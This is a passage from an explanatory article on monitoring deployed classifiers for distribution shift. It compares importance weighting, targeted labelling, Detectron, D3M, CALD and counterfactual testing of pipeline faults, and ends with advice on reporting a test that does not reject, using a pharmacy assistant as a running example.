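Weighting fails completely where the evaluation had no similar inputs. Suppose 10% of messages are now in Polish, the evaluation contained none, and the assistant answers only 20% of them correctly. Accuracy on all messages is then 89.4%, but if the other messages keep their old mix, the weighted estimate stays at 97.1% because there are no Polish messages to weight more heavily. If the evaluation had contained a single Polish message, that message would get a weight of 100, and the estimate would differ by ten points depending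 on whether the assistant answered it correctly. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio q(x)/p(x) has an upper limit or that its exact value is known.

The weights average about 1 if the reference sample covers all the deployment inputs, so a lower average can be a sign that some are not covered. In the Polish example, all the reference messages have a weight of 0.9, so a tenth of the traffic is missing from the reference sample. The team can then report a range instead of a single estimate. Overall accuracy is 87.4% if the assistant gets every Polish message wrong and 97.4% if it gets every one right.

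### Labelling a small sample

A few new labels can narrow that range, especially if the team collects them where the old ones are missing. With 100 deployment messages chosen at random, the team would estimate the accuracy of 89.4% to within about six points. If it labels 100 Polish messages instead and finds 20 correct answers, it can combine the results:

0.9 × 97.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 89.4%.

The margin of error is then about 1.2 points, assuming the team knows the share of Polish messages precisely. This is realistic because the team can count them in the full logs without labelling them.

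The combined estimate also assumes that the assistant still answers the older kinds of question as well as before. A concept shift, such as new opening hours that the assistant doesn't know about, would make that assumption false. Labelling a few dozen ordinary messages would reveal the shift.

### Detectron: measuring how easily models disagree

Labels can take weeks to arrive, so researchers have tried to build tests that detect harmful shifts without them. Ginsberg and colleagues' method, *Detectron*, uses disagreement between models. If two classifiers both fit the training data well but give different answers on new inputs, the training data was not enough to determine how to classify those inputs, and the deployed classifier may be wrong about them.

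The test works as follows:

1. Take the deployed classifier and a small batch of unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. Train a copy to keep giving the right answers on the training data, but to disagree with the original on the batch. The weights in the training objective make one correct answer on the training data worth more than all the disagreements together.
3. Remove the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Repeat this until there are up to five copies.
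4. Record the share of the batch on which any copy disagreed.
5. Do the same for 100 batches of unshifted data, and reject if the deployment batch has a higher share than 95 of them.

A variant of the test compares how uncertain the copies' combined predictions are. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10.1, on Camelyon17 (microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals) and on heart disease records from several countries. These are the powers at the 5% level:

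| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 / 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

Detectron can work with ten inputs because it also learns from the labelled training data and, unlike the other two tests, does not split the batch. The deep-kernel test had less power on CIFAR-10.1 with 50 photographs than with ten, which suggests that its training was unreliable with so few images.

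All three shifts lowered accuracy, so the experiment shows that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not whether it also flags harmless ones. The result also depends on when training stops, because a large network trained for too long learns to disagree on every input, shifted or not, and the test then has no power.

*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron because it performs best with fewer than 100 inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different training objective for the copies, which is equivalent to Detectron's when there are only two categories.

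### D3M and what its guarantees cover

Detectron needs the training data and new training runs for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues avoid both with *D3M*. They give the classifier a final layer that produces a distribution of possible outputs for each input. For each batch, D3M draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for 1,000 batches of evaluation data.

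The guarantees apply to an idealised version. Let H be the set of models whose error on the evaluation distribution is below some limit. Instead of sampling answers, the ideal version searches H for the model that disagrees most with the deployed one. Let d_P and d_Q be the highest disagreement rates any model in H can reach under P and Q. Then:

- If no model in H disagrees with the deployed model more often under Q than under P, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data.
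- If d_Q is larger than d_P, power approaches 100% with enough training and deployment data.
- If some model in H disagrees more often under Q but d_Q is no larger than d_P, power stays near the level, however large the deployment sample.

The proofs assume that a fixed rule determines every label, without noise. The practical version also departs from the ideal one. On CIFAR-10, the sampled answers that disagreed most were right for only 55% of the training images, while the classifier had 70% accuracy on validation data, so those answers do not come from models that would qualify for H.

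If accuracy falls and the true rule is among the models considered, some good model must disagree with the deployed one more often. But disagreement can also rise without a fall in accuracy, because the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement would imply a fall in accuracy, but it requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice an upper limit on the total variation distance. No event's probability can change by more than that distance, so no real shift meets the condition. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged.

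With 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart disease records. With 200 inputs, it detected the shift at least 99% of the time on all three. These figures are for a 10% significance level, while the published comparison uses Detectron's results at 5%. They also leave out training runs in which D3M raised too many false alarms on unshifted data. D3M's settings were chosen partly for their power to detect these same shifts.

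The more informative experiment used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained on admissions before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days. The inputs drifted over the following years, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, while MMD with a deep kernel raised many more. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the deployment data, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

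### How well harm-aimed tests ignore harmless shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* covers a broader range of shifts, seven harmful and seven harmless. It introduces CALD, a test for models that make predictions about a table using labelled examples from it as input. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while still fitting a small labelled set. CALD raises an alarm if the model can easily do both.

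Averaged over the seven shifts of each kind, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data, the alarm rates were:

| Monitor | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| The model's highest output probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, with the TabICL model | 95% | 43% |

CALD is better than MMD at ignoring harmless shifts, but it still raised an alarm on almost half of the batches with harmless shifts. Monitoring the model's confidence alone achieved much of the same improvement over MMD. CALD's learning rate was also chosen separately for each dataset using known shifted data, which a team would not have in advance.

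"Harmless" here means that accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points, so the seven harmless shifts include one that lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A hospital might not accept that loss. The team has to set its own limit on lost accuracy before it can say that a monitor raises too many alarms.

### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The same change in the recorded inputs can come from users' behaviour or from the software that records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If subscribers listen less, more of them will cancel. But if the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records, it fills in zeros, and the inputs look much as they would if people were listening less, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

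They compared three ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cancellations it finds with how many of its warnings are correct. *Optimal transport* pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old label, which assumes that only the recording has changed. These are the average errors:

| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
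|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity was recorded as zero for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked very well when the users had changed, but it did worse than doing nothing when the recording had failed. In that case, it gave more weight to old records of users who really had stopped listening, and those users are much more likely to cancel.

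Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on the labelled reference data:

1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as a flag for each failed match, to find out what went wrong and how often.
2. Introduce the same fault into the reference data.
3. Weight the reference data to match the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

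The team can estimate how much a repair would help by repeating the calculation with one fault removed. If an update to the pharmacy's software started deleting decimal points, the team could delete them from the evaluation questions too and count how many doses the assistant then gets wrong.

The experiments added simulated faults to twelve public datasets and three others with records in time order. On the twelve datasets, when the fault was missing values, assuming the old accuracy still held gave an average error of 3.4 points in estimated accuracy, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 1.7 for the combined method. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values.

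The method assumes that the reference data cover the new population and that, among records with the same values of the unaffected variables, everything else is distributed as before. The main experiments also assumed that the team had identified every fault. When there were four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as more of them went unidentified.

In a simulated twelve-week run of the music service, the method correctly showed in week 6 that a frequent matching failure was hardly worth repairing and that a wrong payment code mattered much more. It missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The labels that would have revealed the fall arrive only after 37 days.

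### Should performance estimates replace input tests?

A team that cares about accuracy could estimate it directly instead of testing inputs. Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on measures of input drift even though these correlate only weakly with lost performance. MMD's 83% alarm rate on harmless shifts also counts against relying on these measures, and people who receive that many pointless alarms will start to ignore them.

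But every estimate without new labels depends on an assumption about the shift. Importance weighting requires that the right answer for a given input hasn't changed and that the evaluation data includes inputs similar to the new ones. The failed match in the music service broke the first assumption. Estimates based on a model's confidence require that confidence to stay accurate on the new inputs. The team can't check this without labels, and the confidence of Leong's safety classifier was badly wrong on the attacks that fooled it. A permutation test needs only exchangeability to keep its false-alarm rate, so it can detect kinds of change that nobody has modelled.

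Input tests can also check the weighting used in an estimate. After weighting, the reference sample should resemble the deployment sample. If a classifier trained on separate data can still tell them apart, the weights haven't fully corrected the shift. An estimate that passes this check can still be wrong, because after a pipeline fault the weighted reference inputs can match the recorded deployment inputs perfectly but have the wrong labels for them.

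The objection is therefore a good reason not to retrain or withdraw a system because of a p-value alone. When the input test raises an alarm, it makes more sense to start by reading the top-scoring inputs and calculating a weighted estimate, which take less work than labeling, and to label new inputs only if a harmful change still seems plausible. If the system can cause serious harm, the team should also label a small random sample regularly, even without an alarm.

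### What to report when the test does not reject

A useful report names the samples, the level, and the size of each planted shift that the test had good power to find. For the pharmacy, it might read:

A test at the 5% level compared 1,000 messages from 1–7 June with 1,000 reference messages and found no significant difference (p = 0.31). In trials with planted shifts, the test detected the shift at least 80% of the time when dose questions rose from 10% to 14% of messages, or when 3% of messages were in Polish. It detected the shift only 12% of the time when half of the dose questions were changed from adults to children. Because the test compares only the messages, it cannot detect changes in which answers are correct.

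The team can convert these sizes into accuracy. A rise in dose questions to 14% would lower accuracy from 97.1% to 96.3%, so missing a slightly smaller rise would do little damage. At 3% Polish messages, accuracy would be 94.8% if the assistant gets a fifth of them right. The change to children's doses would lower accuracy to 94.1%, and this test would usually miss that change. The team should state this prominently in the report, because a reader might otherwise take the large p-value as evidence that children's doses are not a problem.

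A power of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the shift is absent. For a quantity the team can count, a confidence interval gives more information about this particular week. If dose questions made up 10.0% of the reference sample and 10.5% of the deployment sample, the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.2 to +3.2 percentage points. The team can then report that the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about three points. To claim that the change is small enough to ignore, the team still needs a tolerance chosen in advance.
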